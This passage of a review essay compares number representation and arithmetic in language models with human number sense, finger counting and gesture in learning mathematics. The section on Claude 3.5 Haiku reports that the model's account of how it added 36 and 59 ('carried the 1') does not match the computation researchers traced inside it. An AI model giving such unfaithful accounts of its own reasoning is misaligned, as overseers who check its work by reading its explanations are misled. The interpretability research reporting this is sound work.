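Cacioli did the same with durations, from a second to a year, and with distances, from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of quantity and the upper 16 layers of each model. The rank correlation between the measured distances and those predicted by logarithmic spacing ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. For durations, a power law often fitted slightly better than a pure logarithm, and a rank correlation cannot distinguish a logarithm from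 other smooth forms of compression. A third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, also showed the logarithmic pattern for numbers, though less cleanly.

Cacioli checked whether the number of digits could explain the result. Digit count accounted for 8% to 15% of the variation in distances, while logarithmic size accounted for 55% to 63%. The study is much less informative about digit circles. Of its 26 numbers, all those above 9 end in 0 or 5, so the set could hardly reveal a separate circle for each digit. Cacioli also planned to look for repeating patterns only if the three formulas fitted badly, and they did not.

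In the behavioural tests, the models had to say which of two expressions was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama was 75% accurate when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5%, and 89% accurate when it was three times as large. Cacioli estimated Llama's Weber fraction, the smallest relative difference that a subject can reliably detect, at 0.20. This is within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, although the uncertainty runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and the absolute difference between the quantities predicted its answers better than their ratio did. Qwen's was 0.18, with a much wider margin of error.

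Llama resembles people less than one would expect from the figure of 0.20. On the noisy logarithmic scale described earlier, a person with a noise level of 0.20 would get about 57% right when two quantities differed by 5%, and almost 100% when one was three times the other. Llama did much better than that on the hard pairs and worse on the easy ones. Some of its errors probably come from misreading the expressions rather than from an imprecise sense of size.

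Mistral scored 50% even when asked which of two plain numbers was larger, because it kept choosing the same answer position. Its hidden states had the same logarithmic spacing as Llama's. The version of Llama without instruction training also had this spacing and scored 50%. So the spacing develops during ordinary training on text, but a model that has it may still be unable to use it to answer a question.

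Both models performed at chance when comparing durations and distances. The test mixed units, and the models represented "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" quite differently, so they may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes. Cacioli instead treats the result as another case of spacing without competence. The registered plan called for repeating the test with a single unit in this situation, but Cacioli did not do so.

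In the last experiment, a causal intervention, Cacioli trained a probe to find the direction in the hidden states that tracked logarithmic size, then pushed the states along it while the models compared expressions. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern was modest, the push changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as pushes in random directions. At layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random pushes. The two ratios were closer in Mistral, at 2.9 and 2.3. Zhu, Dai and Sui had also concluded that models do not use the number values in their late layers.

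This is good evidence that the layer with the tidiest representation of size need not be the one the model relies on. It is weaker evidence that the late layers don't use size at all. The probe had 4,096 weights to fit 26 numbers, so it fitted perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have fitted equally well. As the Chameleon experiments showed, removing a badly estimated direction can have no effect even when the model depends on the right one. The late layers may also use size in a form that a push along one direction cannot change.

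### Why small numbers get more room

One explanation for the compressed spacing is efficient coding, a general theory of how the senses encode information, which neuroscientists later used to explain Weber's law. A system that can tell apart only a limited number of states will make the fewest serious confusions if it assigns most of them to the values that occur most often. If a number n occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/n, the numbers from 1 to 10 occur about as often in total as those from 10 to 100, or from 100 to 1,000. Each range should then get an equal share of the states, which gives a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal space.

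Text roughly meets this condition. Cacioli counted about six million integers between 1 and 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that frequency fell as n to the power −0.773. At that rate, 10 appears about six times as often as 100. Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/n to favour approximately logarithmic spacing. But if room were directly proportional to frequency, as in the simplest version of the theory, the gap from 10 to 20 would be about 1.7 times the gap from 1 to 2. The models make the two gaps practically equal, so they compress the scale more than the counts alone predict. Cacioli suggests that this is because the hidden state must also represent everything else, which leaves less room for size.

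In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted how often integers up to 10,000 appear in four training collections and measured the spacing of numbers in nine models trained on them. Where large numbers were less rare, the models' number lines were less compressed. Models with less compressed lines were also better at comparing numbers, so compression seems to make comparison harder. But with only four collections, any other difference between them could explain these results.

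Years offer another test of whether models distinguish numbers more finely when people write about them more, because the years people write about most are not the smallest. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of figures from 1525 to 2524, described as either "numbers" or "years". For "numbers", logarithmic distance was the best predictor of most models' ratings. For "years", the larger models made the finest distinctions around the present and rated years as more alike the further they were from it in either direction. An ordinary logarithmic scale starting at zero would give the finest resolution at 1525. The result fits the idea that resolution depends on how much people write about a number, although the main analysis fixed the reference year at 2025, and looser estimates for individual models ranged from 2010 to 2024.

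Studies of this kind can show only that frequency and spacing are correlated. To show that one causes the other, researchers have to change the training text. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did this for a different property of numbers. Models first convert each number from 0 to 999 into a list of values, and these lists contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Fu and colleagues trained a small model on ten billion tokens of text, then trained it afresh on the same text with every number replaced by a random draw that kept the overall frequencies. The patterns remained after this change, and they also appear in the raw frequencies themselves, presumably because people favour round numbers.

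The information that the patterns seem to carry disappeared. Fu and colleagues scored how well a probe could read a number's last digit, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The score was 85 after training on the original text, 29 after training on text with the numbers swapped between passages, and about 0 after training on text with the numbers drawn at random. Frequency alone can therefore leave a convincing pattern that encodes nothing useful, and the same could be true of some of the compression. Nobody has ruled this out by training matched models on texts in which large numbers are as common as small ones.

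### The same arrangement in different tasks

Number lines found with one prompt may not carry over to another. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about counting, comparing, adding, multiplying, finding the next number, and judging whether a number is odd or prime. They used four models, including the older BERT and GPT-2 and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics, and recorded the hidden states about three-quarters of the way through each model.

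They first tested whether the nine numbers keep the same arrangement from task to task. They shifted, rotated and rescaled one task's set of points to fit another's as closely as possible, then calculated the remaining mismatch, which averaged about 0.010. When they shuffled the labels, so that the point for 3 might have to match the point for 8, the mismatch rose to between 0.077 and 0.273.

The arrangements nevertheless sit in different parts of the hidden state. In the mathematical version of Qwen, the main directions of variation for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. The closest pair, finding the next number and finding the previous one, reached 36% to 42%. A linear transformation could still usually turn one task's representation into another's, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. Such correlations tend to be high when there are few examples, so the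 mismatch between directions is stronger evidence. Digits and number words also occupied separate regions with nearly parallel layouts.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a model's concept of number consists of the relations between numbers, and that each task has its own copy of these relations. Separate copies might reduce interference between tasks. Within a single task, the direction for size was almost perpendicular to the direction separating odd from even, at 88.8 degrees, so changing one has almost no effect on the other. The angle between the directions for size and for prime numbers was 68.8 degrees, perhaps because primes become rarer as numbers grow. Hu and colleagues measured the positions of hidden states but did not alter them, so their results don't show whether a model uses the shared arrangement when it switches tasks.

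### Left and right

These number lines run from small to large, but neither end is left or right, because reversing a direction in the hidden state leaves every distance unchanged. The mental number line that psychologists attribute to people also associates small numbers with one side of space and large numbers with the other, and the SNARC effect depends on that association.

Shaki and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 associates small numbers with left and large numbers with right, as people tend to. They told it to answer "left" to numbers below five and "right" to numbers above five, or the reverse, and spaced out the letters of the number words to make the task harder. Its confidence in the correct answer averaged 0.91 when small went with left and 0.74 when small went with right. The same preference appeared in all four versions of the experiment that involved size. The effect reversed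 when GPT-3 only had to judge whether numbers were odd or even, the classic test for people. Its confidence was then 0.68 for the human-like pairing and 0.82 for the opposite one.

Because GPT-3 has no hands and does not read across a page, Shaki and colleagues wondered whether it had learned an association between numbers and space from text, though they found it hard to imagine how text could express one. In *Language statistics explain the spatial-numerical association of response codes*, Hutchinson and Louwerse found that the frequencies of number words and numerals in language mirror the SNARC effect in people's reaction times. If so, a model could acquire something like the effect from word frequencies, as the inheritance claim predicts, and people might get part of theirs from the same source.

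A literature search in December 2026 found no study that looked for a left-right axis in a model's hidden states. Such a study could find the direction that separates "left" from "right" across many sentences and measure its angle to the direction for size. If the two were aligned, pushing the hidden state of 5 towards "left" should make the model more likely to treat it as small. If they were perpendicular, as size and parity nearly are, GPT-3's preference would more likely come from how it chooses words for its answers than from how it represents numbers.

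## How language models add numbers

To find out how a person or a model adds, researchers have to trace the steps between the question and the answer. This is easiest with young children, who often add on their fingers. For *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition* (2026), Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot filmed 207 Swiss children doing small sums every six months from the age of four and a half to seven and a half. At first, the children typically solved 3 + 2 by raising three fingers on one hand and two on the other, then counting all five. Later they counted straight from 1 to 5, and later still they started from 3 and raised only two fingers, for 4 and 5. Eventually they did the sum in their heads.

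Finger counting also seems to help children learn to add. In *Finger counting training enhances addition performance in kindergarteners* (2024), Poletti, Krenger and colleagues taught it to five- and six-year-olds who did not already use it. Their accuracy at addition rose from 37% to 77%, compared with a rise from 40% to 48% among children who had no training. The benefit also appeared in a smaller trial with an active control group. This supports the milder version of the acquisition claim, that bodily supports make learning easier. Children also seem to stop needing the support, since the paper cites evidence that seven- and eight-year-olds who add well without their fingers used to count on them.

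At school, children then memorise a table of one-digit sums and learn a written method for anything larger. To add 36 and 59 in columns, a pupil adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The method works from right to left because the tens depend on the carry. A language model that answers immediately cannot work in this order, because it has to produce the 9 before the 5, or produce 95 as a single token.

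### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give the most detailed account of how models add. They tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, which has the simplest internal design.

A Fourier transform splits a signal into waves and measures the strength of each. Applied to GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers from 0 to 360, it showed strong waves that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Each wave puts the numbers on a circle, so 6, 16 and 26 share one point on the circle with period 10. A Fourier feature represents a number by its position on such a circle. Between 0 and 99, the hidden states also moved steadily along a nearly straight line as the numbers grew.

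Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the circles in one formula, and added a circle with period 100, partly because people write numbers in base ten:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The bracket holds nine values: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the four circles. C is a table of weights, fitted to the model, that converts these values into a full hidden state. With one circle and one line, the numbers would wind upwards like a spring, hence the name "helix". With four circles sharing one line, the shape can't be pictured, but the principle is the same.

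To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers patched it into the model. If GPT-J is working on 12 + 59, for example, they replace the hidden state for 12 with the formula's value for 36 and measure how much the score for 95, the new right answer, rises. Averaged over many such pairs, at the layer where each patch worked best, the model's own hidden state for the new number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. The nine directions along which the hidden states varied most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so they account for most of the helix's effect.

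Two further checks make it unlikely that the formula fit by chance. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, patching it in had no useful effect. When they removed the helix directions from the hidden state, it hurt the model's addition about as much as removing the whole state. These results are strong evidence that GPT-J relies on the helix when it adds.

### Adding by turning

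Adding on a circle works like adding hours on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Each number corresponds to an angle, adding the angles adds the numbers, and full turns drop out. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add in this way and call it the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the angles are as follows:

| Period of circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, without full turns | Meaning |
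|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | the sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | the sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | the sum is 95 or 195 |

The circle with period 100 gives the approximate answer, and the circles with shorter periods make it exact. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, so a slight error there would turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, and odd and even numbers are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. The straight line could distinguish 95 from 195, which are at the same point on each of these circles.

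GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds in stages. A few attention heads, the parallel units of the attention operation, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position in the text, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The small networks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the neurons, the individual units of these networks, were enough for the model to answer 80% of the problems correctly.

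The step in the middle remains a hypothesis. The hidden state contains cosines and sines rather than angles, so the model would need something equivalent to two school formulas:

- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the model. Small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic sometimes use another method, called Pizza, which also starts from circles but combines them differently. Finding the circles therefore doesn't show exactly how the model adds numbers.

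A model could in principle add by moving along its number line, as children do with a ruler. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers. The fit was almost perfect, but adding positions on the line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. They compare the circles in GPT-J's representations to written digits and the line to a slide rule. People also stopped relying on lengths when they needed exact answers.

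GPT-J's addition mistakes resemble human ones but have a different cause. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were ten too low and 28% were ten too high. A pupil whose answer is ten too low has probably forgotten to carry. But GPT-J's errors were not concentrated in sums whose last digits add up to ten or more, as they would be if it were failing to carry. Its scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers ten away from the right answer also score highly. The scores also favour smaller numbers, which explains why its answers are more often too low.

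The helix describes other tasks less completely. For integer division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, it preserved less of the useful information than the nine main directions of variation did. The helix for the sum also explained less of Llama's behaviour than GPT-J's. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is because the small networks in Llama can multiply two signals, which may allow other methods.

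### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found an addition method that is easier to describe in words. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's small networks, made of 30 million features that each tend to respond to a recognisable pattern, such as a number ending in 9. They could then trace which features activated which others as the model processed a prompt, and check the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

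Given 36 + 59, the model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 activated a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activated a feature for sums near 92. The other path found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a feature for that pair of endings, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

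No step in this process corresponds to carrying the 1. The rough path has to be accurate only to within about 5, and the last-digit path uses only the last digits. The features for pairs of last digits work like the table of one-digit sums that children memorise. The two paths also resemble GPT-J's large and small circles, because in both models one part of the code gives the approximate size of the sum and another makes it exact. But looking up a pair of digits in a table does not require rotation, so the two models may carry out this step differently.

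Claude also uses this table when the prompt doesn't ask for a sum. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model gets the last digit from this table.

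Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had arrived at 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. This textbook method is a good explanation of how to do the sum, but they found no sign that the model had used it. They also traced the differently worded question that came before this explanation and found the same features as in the plain sum, so the new wording had not changed the method.

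Lindsey and colleagues propose that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic separately, through whatever adjustments make its predictions more accurate. Nothing in training forces the two to match, so anyone who checks a model's work by reading its own account may be misled. The evidence comes from only one sum, and the tracing method leaves part of the computation unexplained. They say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They could have missed a weak carrying step, but the paths they found are enough to produce the answer.

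### Six months after August

The calendar question is a better test of whether a model uses a human-like picture, because the obvious picture is the wheel of months that many people imagine. Llama-3.1-8B has a similar circle of months, but it answers by adding 6 and 8.

The accuracy figures were the first sign that Llama was not moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues asked it about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with intervals of up to two full cycles:

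| Task | Interval of one cycle or less | Answer reached before the cycle restarts | Answer reached after the cycle restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 100% | 61% |

The last two columns split all the questions, including those with longer intervals, by whether the count passes December, Sunday or midnight. For a model that counts around a wheel, four months after November is no harder to find than four months after January. It is harder for a model that adds ordinary numbers, because 11 + 4 = 15 and no month has that number.

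They then used patching to test for a numerical sum. At layer 18, in the middle of the network, they took the part of the hidden state that held the result of "6 + 8 =" and inserted it while the model processed a question about months. The model should then answer February, whatever the original question was. It did so about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. Patching also worked in the other direction. Inserting the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to make the model produce 14, and the model never produced a month. More than 60% of these patches gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

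This second experiment also showed that when Llama answered a month question incorrectly, it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. For example, to find the month twenty months after October, the model has to compute 10 + 20 = 30 and then convert 30 to June. Among the month questions that Llama answered incorrectly, patching the result into an addition problem produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

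Most of the adding in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that layer. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the others in the layer, accuracy was still 86%. Nearly all the neurons that matter for problems about months, weekdays and hours belong to this group, so the model reuses one adding mechanism for all four tasks.

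The neurons form clusters that match circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 6 + 8, the neurons for period 2 indicate that the total is even, those for period 5 that it leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5, and those for period 10 that it ends in 4. Some of the neurons also show how the model combines the two numbers. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two signals, and in about 17 of the 28, one signal responds to the starting point and the other to the interval, so their product depends on both numbers. In one neuron, the first signal is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the interval leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected this kind of multiplication in GPT-J but could not isolate it.

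Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the circles using only addition problems, then used them to change the model's answers about the calendar. To find the month four months after March, the model normally adds 3 and 4 and answers July. If the researchers set the circles to represent 6, it should answer June. The answers did move towards the chosen target, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, calls their account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Because the circles did not work at their normal size, something else in the hidden state must also carry the sum. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, an independent replication, reports that the same kind of steering produced the intended answer for 55% of weekday questions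 and 65% of month questions.

Llama still seems to use the circle of months to represent which month it has read, and perhaps which month it will name, but to add elsewhere. Joshua Engels and colleagues, who first reported such circles in language models, found that changing a month's position on its circle early in the network changed the answer. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the word "August" throughout the network. At the last position in the text, where the adding happens, the circle did not appear until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model already had the answer. It would be wrong to conclude from the circle in Llama's hidden states that the model adds by moving around it, as people commonly do.

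These results come from one model and from questions about moving forward in time. Feucht and colleagues also did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, which is the step that fails most often.

### Why different models have similar circles

If Llama does not use the circle of months to add, the circle must have another cause. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words appear together. In ordinary text, how often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so June and July appear together about as often as October and November.

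They prove that this regularity is enough to produce a circle in a simple model that learns only from pairs of words. Such a model in effect keeps the strongest patterns in a table of how strongly each word is associated with every other. When the association between words depends only on their distance around a cycle, these patterns are waves. The strongest are a cosine and a sine that complete one turn in a year, and plotting one against the other puts the months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. Years in history do not repeat, so the same theory predicts an open curve for them, which Karkada and colleagues also found.

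The circle of months appeared in simple word models that were trained on Wikipedia and cannot answer calendar questions. It remained when the researchers deleted every sentence that named two months. Many other words are tied to a time of year, so a model can work out where the months belong from the seasonal words that appear near them. This gives the inheritance claim limited support. People live through seasons and write about them, and a model can recover the order of the year from their writing, but that doesn't explain why a model would calculate on the circle.

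The circles for plain numbers are harder to explain because they appear in very different systems. Fu and colleagues found the patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including word embeddings from the 2010s and models built without attention. The frequencies of numbers in text contain the same patterns, so text explains at least this much of the similarity.

As with the shuffled texts described earlier, a visible pattern need not encode anything useful. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same ten billion tokens as a modern model of the same size. The LSTM had a stronger pattern at period 10, but a probe could not predict a number's last digit from the LSTM's representation of it any better than by guessing. A strong pattern guarantees only that when numbers are grouped by last digit, the ten groups have different average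 representations. The representations within each group can still be so scattered that the groups overlap, and Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how strong the pattern is.

They then varied the ingredients to find out what makes the codes usable, again scoring the probes out of 100:

- **Text.** The modern model's score on the last digit fell from 85 to 45 when no passage contained more than one number, and to 41 when the model saw only two tokens at a time. Nearby words and nearby numbers both seem to contribute.
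- **Architecture.** The LSTM stayed at chance until the researchers changed its layers so that each one adds to the existing list of numbers instead of replacing it. Modern language models already work this way.
- **Optimiser.** This is the procedure that adjusts the model's weights during training. Replacing one common optimiser, Muon, with another, AdamW, lowered the modern model's score from 85 to 72 but raised the score of a different design from 77 to 80.

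Tokenisation mattered most in models trained only on addition. Some of these models had to split numbers of up to nine digits into three-digit tokens. The sum of 700 and 800 is 1,500, so its last token is 500 and the 1 goes in the token before. Each output token is therefore a remainder after division by 1,000, and every model trained this way learned clean circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted into a single token, the models had no remainders to work out. The patterns they learned then varied with the optimiser and the random starting point, and the probes performed at about chance.

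The similarity between models has several causes. The shallow patterns come from the text, while usable codes for remainders need suitable text, architecture and training, or a task that forces the model to work with remainders. The similarity also has limits. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found that 22 directions in the hidden states of Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time, largely control its answers to sums. The half of these directions that most resembled Fourier features accounted for only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

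Gemma splits numbers into single-digit tokens, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the tokens may not explain their different results. Levy and Geva found clear digit circles in Mistral 7B, which also splits numbers into digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark had already warned that a model that reads single digits would need extra steps to put them together. The helix therefore seems to be a common way of adding, but not the only one.

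Gemma can also add without following the right-to-left order of the column method. Juan and colleagues took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped the part of the hidden state that holds the number but has no direct influence on the next digit. The model still wrote the shared first digit, but in 78% of cases it then wrote the other number's second digit. Gemma must therefore have worked out the whole answer before writing any of it, whereas a pupil adding in columns works out the digits one by one.

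The periods come from the way people write numbers. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in other bases. In base 15, the probes could read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, which cannot be broken down into smaller cycles in the same way, the probes did no better than chance. Arithmetic doesn't require any particular base, and the usual explanation for base ten is that people have ten fingers. If that is right, the circles in language models trace back to the human body through the written numbers the models learned from.

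## Gesture in learning and proving mathematics

Children who add on their fingers usually stop after a few years, but people of all ages gesture when they explain mathematics. Psychologists define a gesture as a hand movement that accompanies speech and has a meaning but does not act on an object, so miming how to unscrew a jar is a gesture but unscrewing it is not. Most gestures in the experiments below consist of pointing at numbers on a board. Goldin-Meadow, Nusbaum and colleagues note in *Explaining Math* (2001) that people gesture even when their listeners cannot see them, and that people blind from birth gesture when talking to other blind people. Gesturing therefore probably helps the speaker as well as the listener.

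One proposal is that gesturing frees working memory for other tasks. Another is that it brings in ideas the speaker has not yet put into words. Autumn Hostetter and Martha Alibali propose that gestures come from simulated action. They suggest that people thinking about an object partly re-enact seeing and handling it, and that this sometimes produces movement. All three proposals could be true, but they predict different things. If gesture mainly frees memory, it should help with an unrelated task done at the same time. If it introduces ideas, its effect should depend on which gesture people make. If it comes from simulated action, it should be most useful for things people can see or handle.

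### Remembering while explaining

Goldin-Meadow and colleagues tested the memory proposal on 26 children, aged nearly ten on average, and 32 adults. The children solved problems such as 4 + 5 + 3 = __ + 3 at a blackboard, and the adults factored expressions such as x² + 5x + 6. After each problem, the children received a list of one or three words to remember, and the adults received two or six letters. They then explained their solution, with their hands either free to move or kept still on the table, and recalled the list. The more memory capacity the explanation takes up, the less of the list they should remember.

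Both groups remembered more when they gestured. The benefit was reliable for the long lists but not for the short ones, as one would expect if gesture helps when memory is under strain, but the difference in benefit between long and short lists was not significant. Children who got the problems wrong benefited as much as those who got them right. Shorter explanations do not account for the benefit, because the children's explanations took 12.9 seconds on average with gestures and 11.1 without.

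Being told to keep still might also use up memory, in which case gesturing would only seem to help. Nine children and ten adults did not gesture on some of the problems where they were free to. They remembered no more on those problems than when they had to keep still, and on the long lists they remembered less than when they gestured. This is evidence against the objection, but it comes from only 19 people.

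Everyone had already solved the problem, so the experiment measured the effort of explaining a solution. The children's explanations were correct about as often with gestures (64%) as without (67%). The results therefore show that gesture can free mental effort for another task, but they don't show that it improves mathematical reasoning.

The benefit also depends on the task. Overoye and Wilson (2020), in *Does Gesture Lighten the Load?*, used almost the same design but asked 40 students to explain verbal analogies, such as "hat is to head as roof is to ___". The students remembered 42% of the digits on a list when they kept their hands still and 39% when they gestured. In a second experiment, 21 students remembered 38% of the consonants on a list when still and 33% when gesturing. Both differences are small and only just significant. Overoye and Wilson also told students to gesture, whereas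 the 2001 study only allowed it, and gesturing on demand may take effort.

They suggest that gestures can serve as a repeated framework in explanations of factoring because these follow the same steps each time, while each analogy is different. They also found no sign that gesture helped with analogies about shapes and spatial relations, although the simulation proposal might predict that it would.

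Another possibility is that people benefit most from gesturing when they have something to point at. In Hostetter and Bahl (2023), *Comparing the cognitive load of gesture and action production*, participants described a pattern while remembering other information. Compared with keeping still, gesturing helped them remember verbal information only when the pattern was in view. When it was out of view, physically making the pattern helped instead. But neither experiment found a significant difference between gesturing and making the pattern. Overoye and Wilson also cite earlier work in which gesture helped children talk about absent objects.

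A 2012 study that Overoye and Wilson also cite found that meaningless hand movements lighten the load on memory less than meaningful gestures do. This suggests that gesture works through its meaning rather than through movement alone. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues acknowledge that gesture may shift some of the load from verbal to spatial memory instead of reducing the total.

### Teaching children a gesture

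Eight- to ten-year-olds often struggle with problems like 4 + 3 + 6 = __ + 6. Many write 13, treating the equals sign as an instruction to add the numbers before it, and some add all four numbers and write 19. The answer is 7, and a quick way to find it is to notice the 6 on both sides and group the 4 and the 3.

Susan Goldin-Meadow, Susan Wagner Cook and Zachary Mitchell used equation problems to test whether gestures can introduce an idea. All the children learned to say that they wanted to make one side equal to the other. Some also learned to make a V with two fingers under the pair of numbers to group, while others learned a partly correct gesture, with the V under the wrong pair (*With a wave of the hand*, Scientific American). A third group made no gesture. *Gesturing Gives Children New Ideas About Math* (2009) reports that children who made the correct gesture learned the most, followed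 by those who made the partly correct one, then those who made none.

The two gestures did not work equally well, so moving the hands was not enough. The sentence the children memorised does not mention grouping, so they could get that idea only from the V. The children who then began to mention grouping in their own explanations accounted for the benefit. This is good evidence that a gesture can teach an idea, though the link between mentioning grouping and solving the problems is a correlation. Children who had understood grouping in some other way would also be more likely to do both.

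Gesture may also help children remember what they have learned. In *Gesturing makes learning last* (2008), Cook, Mitchell and Goldin-Meadow gave 84 children the same lesson and had them practise the idea that the two sides of an equation are equal, using words, gestures or both. Sherwood reports in *Important Gestures in Learning* that three weeks later, 90% of the children who had learned the idea with gestures, with or without speech, still remembered it, compared with 33% of those who had learned it with words alone. These percentages exclude children who did not learn the idea during the lesson, so they do not compare the full groups the researchers originally formed.

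In *The effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math*, Kersey, Carrazza and colleagues (2024) compared the V gesture with moving number tiles by hand. In the first study, 71 children who had failed every problem on a pretest learned one of the two methods. In the second, another 71 learned both, in one order or the other. The table shows the average number of test problems they solved.

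| Lesson | Straight afterwards | Next day | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture only | 53% | 54% | 63% |
| Tiles only | 47% | 49% | 42% |
| Tiles, then gesture | 49% | 52% | 57% |
| Gesture, then tiles | 54% | 52% | 48% |

Only the children who ended with gesture improved over the month. Kersey and colleagues suggest that the gesture is harder to understand at first, so children process it more deeply. Every group used either gestures or tiles, so the study cannot show whether gesture works better than words alone.

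This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the simulation proposal, because if a gesture helps by re-enacting an action, performing the action should help at least as much. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow (2024), in *Gestures can help children learn mathematics*, suggest that handling the tiles makes children focus on the tiles, while a gesture leaves out the physical details and so encourages abstraction. In an earlier experiment they describe, only children who had gestured could solve problems in new formats, such as 5 + 4 + 6 = 5 + __. But in Kersey's first study, the advantage of gesture was no larger on new formats than on the familiar one. The children who had used tiles were somewhat more likely to add the first two numbers regardless of the format, but this difference fell just short of significance.

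### How large and reliable the benefit is

The meta-analysis *When Our Hands Help Us Understand* (Dargue, Sweller and Jones, 2019) pooled 83 samples with 3,883 people in total and found that gesture moderately improved comprehension, with a larger benefit when learners gestured themselves than when they watched someone else gesture. The effect was positive in 80 of the 83 samples. However, the average sample had only 47 people, and small studies are more likely to be published when their effects are large. The collection also includes two experiments, with 85 and 109 adults, in which gesturing made no reliable difference. Many of the other studies are about stories or language learning rather than mathematics.

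*The effect of embodied learning on students' learning performance* (Liu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) examined physical involvement of any kind, from tracing with a finger to moving the whole body. Such involvement raised performance by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but 17 of the 66 effects were negative, and results varied far more than chance would explain. The average was 0.43 for science and close to zero for computing. The analysis used only the first test in each study, so it cannot show whether the benefits last.

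Larger studies suggest that gesture helps some learners and not others. *How Prior Knowledge, Gesture Instruction, and Interference After Instruction Interact to Influence* (2024) reports an experiment in which 402 children watched video lessons on equations, with or without gestures. The gestures helped overall, but the benefit varied with the kind of problem and the strategies the children used beforehand. This variation suggests that the gestures did not work simply by making children pay more attention, since that should have helped them all.

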